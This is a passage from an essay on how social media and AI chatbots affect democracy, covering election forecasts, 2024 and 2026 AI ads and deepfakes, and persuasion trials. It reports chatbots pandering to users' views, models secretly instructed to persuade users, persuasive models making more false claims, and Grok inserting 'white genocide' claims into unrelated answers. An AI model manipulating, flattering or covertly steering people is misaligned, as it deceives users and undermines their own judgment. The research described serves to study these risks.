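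Experiments on quitting social media in groups also depend on people complying. Felton cites a trial by Kuipers, Irvani and Mujani as suggestive evidence that quitting in groups has larger effects on each person than quitting alone. However, only about a third of the people around the main participants deactivated their accounts, which makes the result harder to interpret. The trial appears to be the one described in Yaputra (2026), *Survey Reveals Impact of Social Media on Mental Health*, with 1,502 social media users from 30 Indonesian provincial capitals.

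Longer trials would help capture feedback, since people, their friends and the algorithm would have time to adjust. Testing for hysteresis requires people who have never used a platform, and they are increasingly hard to find. Felton's ideal trial would encourage whole schools of children who have not yet joined social media to stay off it for years, and compare them with schools given no encouragement.

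Governments are making some changes on a scale that no researcher could. In 2026 Indonesia began to bar under-16s from platforms such as TikTok, Instagram and X. DW reported that the rule would apply to about 70 million children. Platforms removed or deactivated more than 4.8 million suspected underage accounts in the first three months, according to Mathai's *Indonesia blocks 4.8 million underage social media accounts*. Researchers could compare Indonesian teenagers just under and just over the age limit, but the two groups have friends in common, so the ban would also affect the older group and make the comparison less clear. They could also compare Indonesia with its neighbors, which differ from it in many other ways. Either comparison would be more useful for studying teenagers' moods than elections, since most of the children affected will not vote for years.

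## Past forecasts about the internet, AI and elections, and what happened

Politicians, scholars and pollsters predicted the internet's effect on democracy long before anyone had measured it. Their record is a guide to how much to trust similar predictions about AI.

Scoring a forecast requires a resolution criterion, a rule fixed in advance that uses something observable and a date to decide whether the forecast came true. If the forecaster also gives a probability, the usual grade is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). A forecaster who gave 90 percent to something that happened scores (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01. If it did not happen, she scores 0.81. Saying 50 percent every time scores 0.25, so a forecaster with a higher average did worse than if she had always said 50 percent. The best-known forecasts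 about the internet and democracy came without probabilities, so nobody can grade them this way, but some are clear enough to judge.

### Liberation technology

In March 2000 President Bill Clinton compared China's attempts to control the internet to nailing Jell-O to a wall. He gave no date, but he named a country and an outcome, which most later forecasters did not. He was wrong. More than a billion Chinese people are now online under one of the world's most elaborate censorship systems, and the Communist Party is still in power.

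The political scientist Larry Diamond popularized a name for the broader hope in *Liberation Technology* (2010). The article described how citizens were using phones, blogs and social networks to report abuses, organize protests and monitor elections. Diamond was more careful than the title suggests, and warned that autocrats were learning to use the same tools and that political organization and strategy would help decide who won. This view was sensible but hard to prove wrong, since it fits both a dictator's fall and his survival.

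The Arab uprisings began a few months later, and bolder versions of the idea spread. Wael Ghonim, a Google employee whose Facebook page helped start the Egyptian protests of 2011, said the internet was all you needed to liberate a society. Egyptians elected a president in 2012, and the army removed him in 2013. Ghonim later said he had been wrong.

The best-known dissenter was the writer Evgeny Morozov, whose book *The Net Delusion* came out in January 2011, the month the Egyptian protests began. He argued that dictators could use the internet for censorship, propaganda and surveillance, and that most people went online for entertainment, not to overthrow governments. He looked badly mistaken for a few weeks, but the rollout studies support him on countries that censored the internet, and support Diamond on freer ones such as Malawi. A forecast that the internet would hurt incumbents except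 where they censored it would have been more accurate than general optimism or skepticism.

Diamond's argument was mostly about dictatorships, so it was little help in predicting what happened in Europe. Beppe Grillo had founded the Five Star Movement in Italy nine months before the article appeared.

### A reassuring survey and a gloomy one

Worry about the internet in established democracies is older than social media. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein warned in *Republic.com* (2001) that people online might hear only opinions they already held, now called an echo chamber. Pew tested the idea during the 2004 presidential campaign in *The Internet and Democratic Debate* and found that internet users had heard more arguments about the candidates and the main issues, including arguments against their own side, than similar people who were offline.

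Pew's finding has held up fairly well. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) cites later research in which most people did not live in sealed bubbles and often met opposing views. But the finding was not a good reason for reassurance, because people can hear the other side without liking it, as the studies of hostile posts on Twitter and X showed. The survey was designed around the concerns of 2004, when Facebook was a few months old and open only to students, and did not cover how people would react to opposing views on social media.

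By 2020 pessimism had become more common than optimism. Pew and Elon University asked technologists, scholars and activists how people's use of technology would affect "core aspects of democracy and democratic representation" between then and 2030. Of the 979 who answered, 49 percent expected it mostly to weaken them, 33 percent expected it mostly to strengthen them, and 18 percent expected no significant change.

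The 49 percent is a share of respondents, not a probability, and the respondents were not a random sample of experts, so the canvass doesn't show that experts put the odds at about even. Unlike most forecasts of its kind, it does have a deadline. But even if V-Dem's measures of democracy are clearly lower in 2030 than in 2020, the pessimists would still have to show that technology caused the fall and that the harm outweighed benefits such as cleaner elections in Malawi. Pew and Elon didn't specify how to weigh harms against benefits, so optimists and pessimists could both claim to have been right.

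### The warnings about AI

Fears about AI and elections predate ChatGPT. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan recount several in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. In 2019 OpenAI held back the largest version of its text generator GPT-2, partly because people might use it to produce misinformation. Before the 2020 election, commentators worried about deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI. In 2023 Meta openly released a much stronger model, LLaMA, and news outlets again reported fears of widespread misinformation. Kapoor and Narayanan know of no large-scale voter persuasion traced to LLaMA or similar models.

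The warnings grew louder before 2024, when countries with nearly half the world's people held elections. Simon and Altay quote predictions of a "tech-enabled Armageddon" and of elections getting "screwed up". They also cite a survey in which 86 percent of AI researchers were significantly or extremely concerned about AI and the spread of false information. Such concern doesn't imply that the researchers thought a disaster was likely, since someone who gives a disaster a 5 percent chance may reasonably be very concerned about it.

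In January 2024 the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk over the next two years, followed by extreme weather. It added that AI was "amplifying manipulated and distorted information that could destabilize societies".

The two years to January 2026 included wars in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan. It's hard to name a harm on that scale that came mainly from false information, so the ranking looks wrong if taken literally. But one could argue that propaganda helped to prolong those wars, and the Forum had set no rule for deciding how much of a war's severity to attribute to it. The ranking also came from a survey of experts and leaders, so it is better evidence of what worried them that winter than of what was likely to happen.

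### What observers found after the 2024 elections

Some researchers had predicted the opposite before the elections. Kapoor and Narayanan argued that AI would not cause a "misinformation apocalypse", because falsehoods were already easy to produce and the hard part was getting people to see them. Simon had also published a skeptical argument in 2023.

Simon and Altay collected counts of AI-made content from the elections of 2024:

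| Where | What researchers or companies counted | AI's part |
|---|---|---|
| India | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages | Fewer than 24 messages |
| Bangladesh | Items that fact-checkers examined | 1.9% were deepfakes |
| United States | Examples of election misinformation | About 6% |
| Britain | Viral AI fakes in the general election | 16 cases |
| European Union and France | Viral AI fakes in both elections | 11 cases |
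| Meta's platforms worldwide | Misinformation that fact-checkers rated | Under 1% |

The fact-checking organization PolitiFact reported in *Not the AI election* that AI did not drive the two big false stories of the last weeks of the U.S. campaign, about immigrants eating pets and about hurricane relief. But one researcher told PolitiFact that deepfakes seemed to stir up hostility between the parties, an effect that a count of false stories would miss.

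In the most detailed study, Kapoor and Narayanan examined all 78 cases of AI use in the 2024 elections that *Wired* had collected from around the world. For each case, they asked whether anyone had meant to deceive people and what the same thing would have cost without AI. They found no intent to deceive in 39 cases. For example, a Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis used a clone of it to speak to voters, and journalists in Venezuela used AI avatars to read the news so that the government could not punish them. Another four cases were financial scams that used politicians' faces, and the remaining 35 were attempts at political deception.

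Each of the deceptive fakes would have cost at most a few hundred dollars to make without AI, for example by hiring a video editor or a voice actor. In the best-known case, a robocall with a cloned voice of President Joe Biden told people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. PolitiFact reported that a street magician made the audio in 20 minutes for $1. A human impersonator would have cost more but could have done the same job.

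The cost argument is convincing for a single recording but weaker for thousands of them. Ten thousand versions of a message, each for a different audience, would cost about $10,000 at a dollar apiece and $2 million at $200 apiece. Kapoor and Narayanan would answer that the sender still has to find people to watch all ten thousand, and they think the people most likely to watch already believe the message.

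The larger weakness is that the counts come from fact-checkers, who see what people recognize as AI and report to them. This favors crude images and famous voices. AI-written text is much harder to spot. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes* (Ahmed, 2026) describes OpenAI's announcement in October 2026 that it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to write nearly 100 false news stories under the names of seven invented reporters. Legitimate outlets had published the stories, which a database of deepfakes would not include.

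Simon and Altay concede that the data are poor, but argue that if AI had swayed large numbers of voters, it would have left traces such as unexplained gaps between polls and results. This argument is strong against a 10-point effect but weak against a 1-point effect, because polls often miss by more than a point for other reasons. They rightly conclude only that the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects on the 2024 elections, and they leave subtler ones open.

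### The 2026 midterms

AI was much more visible in the American midterm elections of November 2026. The most careful tally comes from the Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group that tracks political advertising. It looks for ads that carry an AI disclaimer, that journalists or an ad-tracking firm have identified as AI-made, or that seem to contain AI images. Its *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) reports 33 such ads by May, with about $20 million spent on them, and 164 by early September, with almost $80 million spent.

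Greenwood (2026) reports in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* that the spending, as of October 11, covered 220 ads, compared with less than $50,000 spent in the whole 2024 campaign. Republicans paid for 81 percent of the ads and Democrats for 12 percent. Only 27 percent of the ads disclosed that they used AI. After the election, Deck (2026) reported a final figure of $187 million from the journalism institute Poynter in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*.

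Some of these ads were plainly deceptive. One for Ken Paxton, the Republican Senate candidate in Texas, showed an AI version of his opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and giving a speech he never gave. Other campaigns used AI only to replace stock footage, such as a handshake (Rogelberg 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*). The $187 million total counts the full cost of showing an ad even if only a few seconds of it came from AI, so it does not measure spending on deceptive ads. It also undercounts AI use, because many ads use AI in ways that nobody can detect.

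The $187 million looks smaller beside all political advertising. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026) reports that total ad spending had passed $7 billion by late October, so the share would be less than 3 percent even if nobody had bought another ad after that. Still, the figure has grown more than three-thousandfold since 2024, and closer attention from researchers can explain at most a small part of that growth.

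None of these figures measures influence. Ten days before the vote, Dale Leal (2026), in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, called the ads' electoral and social impact "yet to be seen". Republicans bought most of the ads, but comparing Republican results in places with and without them could mislead. Campaigns spend most where races are close or going badly, so the ads might appear to lose votes that the candidate was going to lose anyway. Studies of broadband have the same problem when a phone company wires the suburbs first, because suburbs may already differ politically from other places.

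Studies of ordinary political advertising are the best guide for now. In one that Simon and Altay cite, campaigners showed 1.7 million persuadable American voters an average of 754 ads each over eight months, with minimal effect. Another team removed political ads from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election and found no effect on attitudes or turnout. AI ads would have to be much more persuasive than ordinary ones to swing many races. Travis Ridout, a director of the Wesleyan project, is more worried that voters will decide they can't believe anything. That could happen even if AI ads won no votes, and a study of vote shares would not detect it.

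### Asking a chatbot how to vote

Voters can also turn to AI themselves. Shortly before the midterms, Pew found that 8 percent of American adults had used a chatbot for information about the election (Bode and Groome, *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, 2026). A survey by a foundation linked to political consultants suggests wider use. It found that one in five voters planned to use AI to look into a race, and twice as many had already got election details from an AI summary in search results, according to the Chinese state news agency (Xinhua, *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections*, 2026).

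The figures of 8, 20 and 40 percent need not conflict. One covers what people remember doing with a chatbot, another covers intentions, which people often fail to act on, and the third includes anyone who searched the web and saw a summary at the top of the page. A forecast made in 2024 that "a fifth of Americans will use AI for election information in 2026" would have been right or wrong depending on which survey it referred to.

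Kevin Greene of Princeton University checked what chatbots and Google's AI summaries told people about who could vote and when, where and how to do it. Bode and Groome report that most answers were accurate 92 to 95 percent of the time, and that accuracy was consistently lower in Spanish than in English or Chinese.

Whether this is reassuring depends on how many people ask. If each of the 8 percent, or about 21 million adults, asked one question about voting rules, an error rate of 5 to 8 percent would produce between 1 and 1.7 million wrong answers. Few people would lose their vote as a result, since many errors are trivial and people can check with an election office. The harm also depends on what people would have done otherwise, since the chatbot may be better than a misinformed relative but is worse than the county's website.

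Tests of how AI tools handle election misinformation gave mixed results. Between February and August 2026, Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, presented six chatbots with common false claims about elections, and all six consistently refused to endorse them. But every AI tool the team asked for deceptive images, audio or video produced some that were convincing. Most of the chatbots also failed to recognize fakes, even ones they had made. In follow-up tests in October, some tools had become more cautious and others less.

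A 2023 forecast that chatbots would spread election conspiracies would have been mostly wrong about their text, at least in this test. A forecast that AI companies would stop their tools from making fake election images would also have been wrong. But the test measures only what the tools can produce, not whether their output affects elections.

### Whether alarm or calm has the better record

Simon and Altay think the alarm over AI and elections fits a pattern that the psychologist Amy Orben calls the "Sisyphean cycle of technology panics". People fear each new medium, researchers slowly find that its effects are modest, and by then the public has moved on to the next one. Kapoor and Narayanan add an example from 1912, when a bill in the US Congress would have made it a crime to retouch photographs without the subject's consent. The bill died in the Senate.

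The examples are real, but they are a biased sample, because people call an alarm a panic only after it has proved excessive. A fair count would also include alarms that proved justified and disasters that too few people foresaw. Fears that radio would hypnotize ordinary listeners look silly now, but anyone who warned in 1993 that Rwandan broadcasters might help start a massacre was right.

Warnings can also prevent what they predict. Regulators fined the man behind the Biden robocall $6 million, and PolitiFact notes that the case stood out partly because nobody repeated it. Google and OpenAI stopped their chatbots from answering many election questions late in the 2024 campaign. These steps may have helped, but they can't explain most of the calm. Anyone determined to deceive voters could still use simple editing, and many did. One American project found such "cheap fakes" seven times as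 often as AI fakes.

The other reading of the record is that reassuring forecasts have also been wrong, so early findings of no effect predict little. The best evidence is from the broadband studies, where data up to 2008 showed mainly lower turnout, with little sign of the Five Star Movement's success in Italy or of the gains that mobile internet later brought right-wing parties across Europe.

The 2024 elections came less than two years after the release of ChatGPT. Facebook opened to the general public in September 2006, so a verdict on its political effects at the same stage would have come in the summer of 2008, when commentators were admiring Barack Obama's use of social networks.

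People who were calm about social media were still right about some things. Boxell and colleagues found in 2017 that the internet explained little of the growth in American polarization, and larger and better experiments since then have mostly supported that finding. The calm view was more accurate about how warmly ordinary users feel toward the other side, which is easier to test directly, than about which parties would succeed. It failed there because politicians needed years to learn how to use social media.

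How long a null finding stays useful also depends on why it was null. If many people encounter a technology and don't change, that suggests it has little effect on them, but if few people encounter it, the study shows only that it was rare. Most of the evidence from 2024 is of the second kind. Simon and Altay reason that AI can't have had much effect on an election in which campaigns seldom used it for persuasion. This is correct for 2024 but a poor guide to 2026, when campaigns spent more than three thousand times as much on AI ads. Their evidence that hundreds of conventional ads barely move voters should stay useful longer, though it may not apply to long conversations with a chatbot, which have changed some opinions in controlled trials.

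A forecaster who always predicted no large effect at the next election would have been right most of the time, but one who predicted no large effect within ten years would have been wrong about Europe. People who say it's too early to judge AI therefore have a point, but they should also say by what date we should be able to judge it, because otherwise they can give the same reply after every election.

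### The same mistakes

The table sets out how some of these forecasts would fare if someone tried to score them.

| Forecast | Outcome | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton, 2000: China can't control the internet | Fairly clear | None | Wrong |
| Ghonim, 2011: the internet is enough to free a society | Fairly clear | None | Wrong about Egypt |
| Half of the Pew and Elon respondents, 2020: technology will mostly weaken democracy | Vague | 2030 | Open, and may stay open |
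| World Economic Forum, 2024: misinformation is the most severe short-term risk | Vague | Two years | Looks wrong, but has no agreed test |
| Various commentators, 2023–2024: AI will wreck elections | Vague | The 2024 elections | No sign of it |
| Kapoor and Narayanan, before 2024: AI won't cause a misinformation apocalypse | Vague | None | Right so far |

Vagueness is the most common fault in these forecasts, including the skeptics' ones. Nobody has said how bad things must get to count as an apocalypse, so a prediction that there won't be one is very hard to prove wrong. Simon and Altay's doubt that AI will "upend" elections in the coming years is vague in the same way. If AI ads moved 2 percent of votes in 2028, which could decide several close races, alarmists and skeptics could both say they had been right.

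Most forecasters also assume that the effect will go in one direction. Clinton and Ghonim expected freedom, and the commentators of 2023 expected chaos. Yet the same 3G networks exposed corruption, strengthened some populists and hurt those already in office. A forecaster who had to choose between "mostly strengthen" and "mostly weaken" could not have expressed these mixed effects.

Finally, people confuse the supply of a message with its influence. Buying an AI ad or getting a chatbot to draw a fake image has an effect only if someone sees the message, believes it and acts on it, and most messages fail at one of these steps. Skeptics make the reverse mistake when they infer from a small number of deepfakes that the effect must be small. Alexei Navalny's film about the Russian prime minister would have added one item to a database of political videos, yet word of it reached many Russians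 who had never been online.

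## How AI could affect democracy, and how far the social media record applies

AI could affect democracy in several ways. Word of Navalny's film spread because a person made it and other people talked about it, whereas a chatbot can write a political argument and discuss it with each reader. Other kinds of AI can do some of the work of clerks, soldiers and police. The social media record is fairly useful for forecasting AI's effects on persuasion, less useful on polarization, and almost no use on whether governments will still need their citizens.

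### Conversations that change minds

Two trials of persuasion by chatbot came out in December 2025, a very large one in *Science* and a smaller one in *Nature*. In the *Science* paper, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) collected 76,977 responses from British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, then discussed it with one of 19 language models that the researchers had instructed to change their minds. The chats covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average.

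The average chat moved agreement by 9.4 points compared with a control group. Talking with a model changed people's views 41 to 52 percent more than reading a 200-word message by the same model.

How developers trained a model affected its persuasiveness more than its size did. Ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o of the same size but with different training were 3.5 points apart. Giving the model information about the user added less than half a point, which is evidence against the popular fear of messages tailored to each voter's weaknesses. The most effective instruction was to supply facts and evidence, which raised the effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points.

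"Facts" here means checkable claims, true or not. In fact-checking, 81 percent of the claims were rated accurate, but the share fell as the models became more persuasive. When the researchers told the later version of GPT-4o to use information, the share of accurate claims dropped from 78 to 62 percent. They estimated that a model using every technique at once would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among those who disagreed at first. Almost 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average.

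False claims didn't seem to help persuade people, since one model that the researchers told to make things up made more of them but was no more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on both trials, suspects that a model pushed to make more and more claims eventually runs out of true ones (Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*).

The *Nature* trial, by Hause Lin and colleagues, tested views of candidates by having more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot that promoted either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 election (Vargiu and Nai 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). According to Waldron, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of ads tested in 2016 and 2020. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward him, though Science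 in Poland gives this figure as 2.3. Similar chats moved opposition voters in Canada and Poland by about 10 points, perhaps because they had less settled views of their candidates than Americans had of Trump. In all three countries, the chatbots that promoted right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims.

On such a scale, where 100 means full support for Harris, a Trump supporter who moves from 20 to 24 will still vote for Trump. A 4-point shift therefore does not mean that 4 percent of voters changed sides.

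Newer models have since beaten professional persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 with online workers, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The models moved people by about 14 points and the debaters by about 8. After two four-hour sessions practicing against the model that had beaten them, the debaters still lost by 4 points. In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased donations by about 7 pence over a control group, while the AI increased them by 21 pence.

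The models' advantage came from how much they said. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to short messages at human typing speed, they made about 12 and only tied with the debaters. Listeners were bad at spotting errors, and the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether people felt their partner had lied.

Most of the persuasive effect wore off. In the *Science* trial, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, and in the *Nature* trial about a third did. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, while the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to a level indistinguishable from zero. A campaign would therefore do best to hold its conversations just before an election, when voters are also hearing most from the other side.

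### Paid conversations and ordinary use

Participants in these trials were paid to discuss a political issue with a chatbot built to persuade them, and most gave their answers a few minutes later. In ordinary life people choose the subject, can leave at any time, and hear other arguments afterwards. The trials measure how persuasive such a conversation is, but not how often people would have one.

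Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tried to measure both. They built their own chatbot service and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of these had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

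Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved views by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, those effects correspond to changes in support of about 1 and 21 percentage points.

The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the people it was meant to persuade never saw the argument, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. Rarity doesn't fully explain the weak effect, since the estimate was only about 0.07 standard deviations even among people who saw the argument because of the hidden instructions. A brief aside in a conversation about household budgets seems to persuade people much less than a sustained debate.

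Part of the tenfold gap may come from timing. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, but most people in the other group had heard the hidden arguments days or weeks earlier. Among people who had an opening for the subject in the last 24 hours, the hidden persuasion had an effect of about 0.1 SD. That is still less than a third of the open conversation's effect, and the researchers chose this comparison after seeing the data.

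Users were also somewhat more likely to notice that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it, so a company that pushed harder would risk losing customers. But the experiment tested only secret instructions in a prompt. A company could also train a model to persuade, which was more effective in the *Science* trial. The experiment also probably made persuasion easier than it is in real life, because participants were paid to have at least ten conversations a week and few Americans have firm views on basic income.

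Few people raise politics with a chatbot unprompted. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, for the last week of September 2026. About half a percent of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about one in 10,000 asked for a voting recommendation.

A rough calculation shows how much this limits the risk. Suppose that the 8 percent of American adults who used a chatbot for information about the 2026 midterms each had one conversation as persuasive as the open one. If they voted at the same rate as everyone else, the result would move by 0.08 × 21, or about 1.7 points, which could decide a close vote. But the estimate assumes that rival companies' chatbots all push in the same direction, that nobody's change of mind fades before election day, and that voters are as easy to move on candidates as on basic income.

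The social media record is a fair guide to this kind of hidden persuasion. It suggested that a message would lose most of its force between the sender and the ballot box, as Velez and colleagues found. The effect they measured was about as large as that of leaving Facebook in 2020, though the Facebook trial measured hostility and theirs measured a policy view. The record is a worse guide to persuasion through conversation, because reading a feed never involved having one's objections answered for a quarter of an hour.

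Early null results may not last, as the Five Star Movement's later success in towns with broadband showed. The trial by Velez and colleagues tested what happens when a company hides its purpose from indifferent users, which is quite different from a popular politician's supporters wanting to talk to his chatbot every day.

### Chatbots and polarization

Social media let almost anyone publish, and the people who post most about politics are unusually partisan. Chatbots might have the opposite effect. The Financial Times journalist John Burn-Murdoch, quoted in Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026), groups TikTok with the printing press, because both opened publishing to outsiders, and chatbots with radio and television, which few people could afford to run. Dan Williams, who argued that social media took power from the gatekeepers, calls language models a "technocratising" force that shifts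 influence back toward experts (Roper, 2026, *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*).

In *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, Burn-Murdoch tested this idea by putting a large set of survey questions about policy and society to the most widely used chatbots. On average, all of them steered conversations away from extreme positions. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, steered toward the center-right, while GPT, Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek steered toward the center-left. The chatbots almost never agreed with conspiracy theories about rigged elections or vaccines. The pattern held even when they had information about the user's politics.

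*AI Pandering* (2026) tested ChatGPT and Grok by having language models play users with various political outlooks and hold long conversations with them about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. In 60 to 90 percent of conversations, the chatbot moved toward the user's initial view. The chatbots also recommended different news sources and expressed more or less confidence in the same fact depending on who seemed to be asking. This pandering was strongest with users who held extreme views.

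Both results can be true. Suppose a user's views are at 95 on a left-to-right scale, and a chatbot's answers drift from 50 to 70 during their conversation. The chatbot has pandered by moving 20 points toward her, but its answers are still 25 points more moderate than her views. Whether she ends up less extreme depends on whether she takes in the moderate content or only notices the agreement.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments with 3,285 participants. Brief conversations with flattering chatbots made people's political attitudes more extreme and more certain, and disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect. People preferred the flattering chatbots and thought them unbiased. However, the researchers had made these chatbots unusually flattering or disagreeable. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) point out in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*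 that standard models had no effect in the same research.

Conlon and Schwardmann ran an experiment with 1,500 people and 30 decisions, such as how to invest money, how much to give a stranger and whether to support a public policy. Participants first indicated which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument for a participant's side than against it. Yet people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than similar people who had not used a chatbot. Of 249 experts the researchers surveyed, 82 percent predicted that the gap would widen.

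Their explanation is that people expect some flattery and discount it, but still learn from the facts and counterarguments that come with it. Making the chatbot more flattering weakened the effect but did not push people apart. Participants also found the more flattering version less useful, so companies may have little reason to increase flattery much. The result is encouraging, but the chats were short, and splitting an investment doesn't involve party loyalty.

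Evidence on hostility between parties is thinner. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) describes an experiment in which Americans talked with chatbots that behaved unlike typical supporters of a party. Affective polarization fell, but people's views on the issues hardly changed. When a chatbot from their own side disagreed with them, polarization fell mainly because they felt cooler toward that side, as also happened with the redesigned social media feeds of Stray and colleagues. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) reports that discussing a political issue with an AI did not reduce affective polarization in every case. The result depended on whether people argued for their own view or had to defend the opposite one.

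The social media record is a weak guide to how chatbots could affect democracy. In Haidt's account, platforms make people hostile by having them perform for an audience and showing them their opponents at their worst, and neither happens in a private conversation with a chatbot. X's algorithm had lasting effects partly because people kept following accounts they had found through it, and a chatbot has no accounts to follow.

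Partisan television may be a closer precedent than social media. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) reports that most of the larger language models lean slightly left. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,144 Americans, in which ChatGPT was less persuasive to people who had read a warning that it had learned from sources favoring the other party. If conservatives come to see most chatbots as liberal, they may switch to one that suits them better, much as many left the main networks for Fox News. Each chatbot could then make its own users' views more moderate while the two camps learned different facts.

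### Rulers who need fewer people

Some of the most serious worries don't depend on changing anyone's opinion. Jackson and Woolley (2025), in *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy*, urge observers to look past the 2024 elections to three longer-term risks:

- AI could replace political communication between people, which would erode representative democracy.
- It could speed up the concentration of wealth and power until only the façade of democracy is left.
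- Economic trends in media and technology could starve the remaining sources of trustworthy information.

The first risk could arise if voters use AI to write letters to a senator, whose office then uses AI to summarize them. The senator would receive more mail but learn less about which issues people care about enough to write about themselves. The third risk could arise if chatbots answer questions using newspapers' reporting and readers stop visiting the newspapers that paid for it.

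In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon also worries that people may lose faith in election results if they come to believe that politicians use AI to meddle with elections, even if the meddling is rare or imaginary. Many people already dislike the idea of governments, parties and news organizations using AI.

The most far-reaching argument concerns why democracy exists. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) argues that rulers shared power largely because they needed ordinary people. Rulers needed soldiers, and European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars. Industry needed educated workers, who could bargain for rights. As wealth became more equal, the rich had less to fear from voters who might tax them. Once established, democracies also tended to make better decisions than dictatorships such as the Soviet Union,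 whose planners could not process enough information to run an economy.

AI could weaken each of these conditions. Automating weapons and offices reduces the need for soldiers and workers. If a few people own the machines, they have more to lose from redistribution. Surveillance makes repression easier, and a dictator with good AI could handle the information that overwhelmed Soviet planners. The result might resemble the Gulf monarchies, whose rulers live on oil revenue and provide services to citizens without giving them much say.

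The argument has gaps, some of which von Knebel acknowledges. Economic growth seems to protect democracies from starting to decline, and AI may bring a lot of it. Cheap autonomous weapons could spread to ordinary citizens and make rulers fear the public again. Forecasts of AI's effect on inequality differ, and there have been too few democracies to test theories of this kind well. The theory also explains why elites might want to end democracy better than it explains how they would do it. Voters whose jobs are disappearing could still vote to tax the owners of the machines.

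The recent cases of democratic decline fit the theory unevenly. Venezuela, which fits the internet explanation worst, fits this one fairly well because its government relied on oil revenue. But Hungary and Turkey depended on their workers throughout, and Orbán and Erdoğan still weakened democracy. A government that needs its citizens may find it harder to ignore them, but its leaders won't necessarily respect the rules.

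No broadband study, not even a perfect estimate of how 3G affected the populist vote, could answer von Knebel's question. Broadband left governments as dependent on workers, soldiers and taxpayers as before, so there was no change in that dependence to study. Rollout studies also rely on comparing regions, which doesn't work for changes that affect every region at once, such as a government packing the courts or replacing conscripts with drones. Research on oil states and on wartime extensions of the vote is more relevant, though it covers few countries.

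### AI and social media compared

Several of the differences between the two technologies affect what researchers can learn.

| | Social media | AI chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Who produces the content | Other users, politicians and publishers | The model itself |
| What the company controls | Which posts each user sees | What the model writes |
| Speed of adoption | Facebook took about eight years to reach a billion monthly users | ChatGPT took less than four to reach a billion weekly users |
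| Personal tailoring | A different selection of posts for each user | A newly written answer for each user |
| People without it | Many places got fast internet years after others | Most people online could use it within months |

Since the model produces the content, its maker can change what millions of people read by editing one set of instructions. In May 2025, Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into answers about baseball and sinus treatments. Velez and colleagues cite the episode to illustrate the fear that companies will steer their users. Newspapers reported it within days, which also shows how crude steering can fail. Velez and colleagues suggest that outsiders could audit chatbots by asking the same questions repeatedly and looking for changes, which is harder with a social media feed because each user's feed is different.

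Only a few companies make the most popular chatbots. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that these companies would gain influence even if every campaign had equal access to their models, since they could decide which positions the models will argue for. But control over persuasive AI may be less concentrated than control over a social network. In Hackenburg and colleagues' *Science* trial, a small model that anyone can download became at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o after some extra training. A small party can run such a model, but would still have to find people willing to talk to it.

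Tailoring messages to the individual has mattered less than many people expected, at least within a single conversation. Velez and colleagues invited participants to import the profiles their usual chatbots had built of them, and hidden persuasion still had little effect. Neither result rules out a larger influence from a chatbot that someone has relied on for years.

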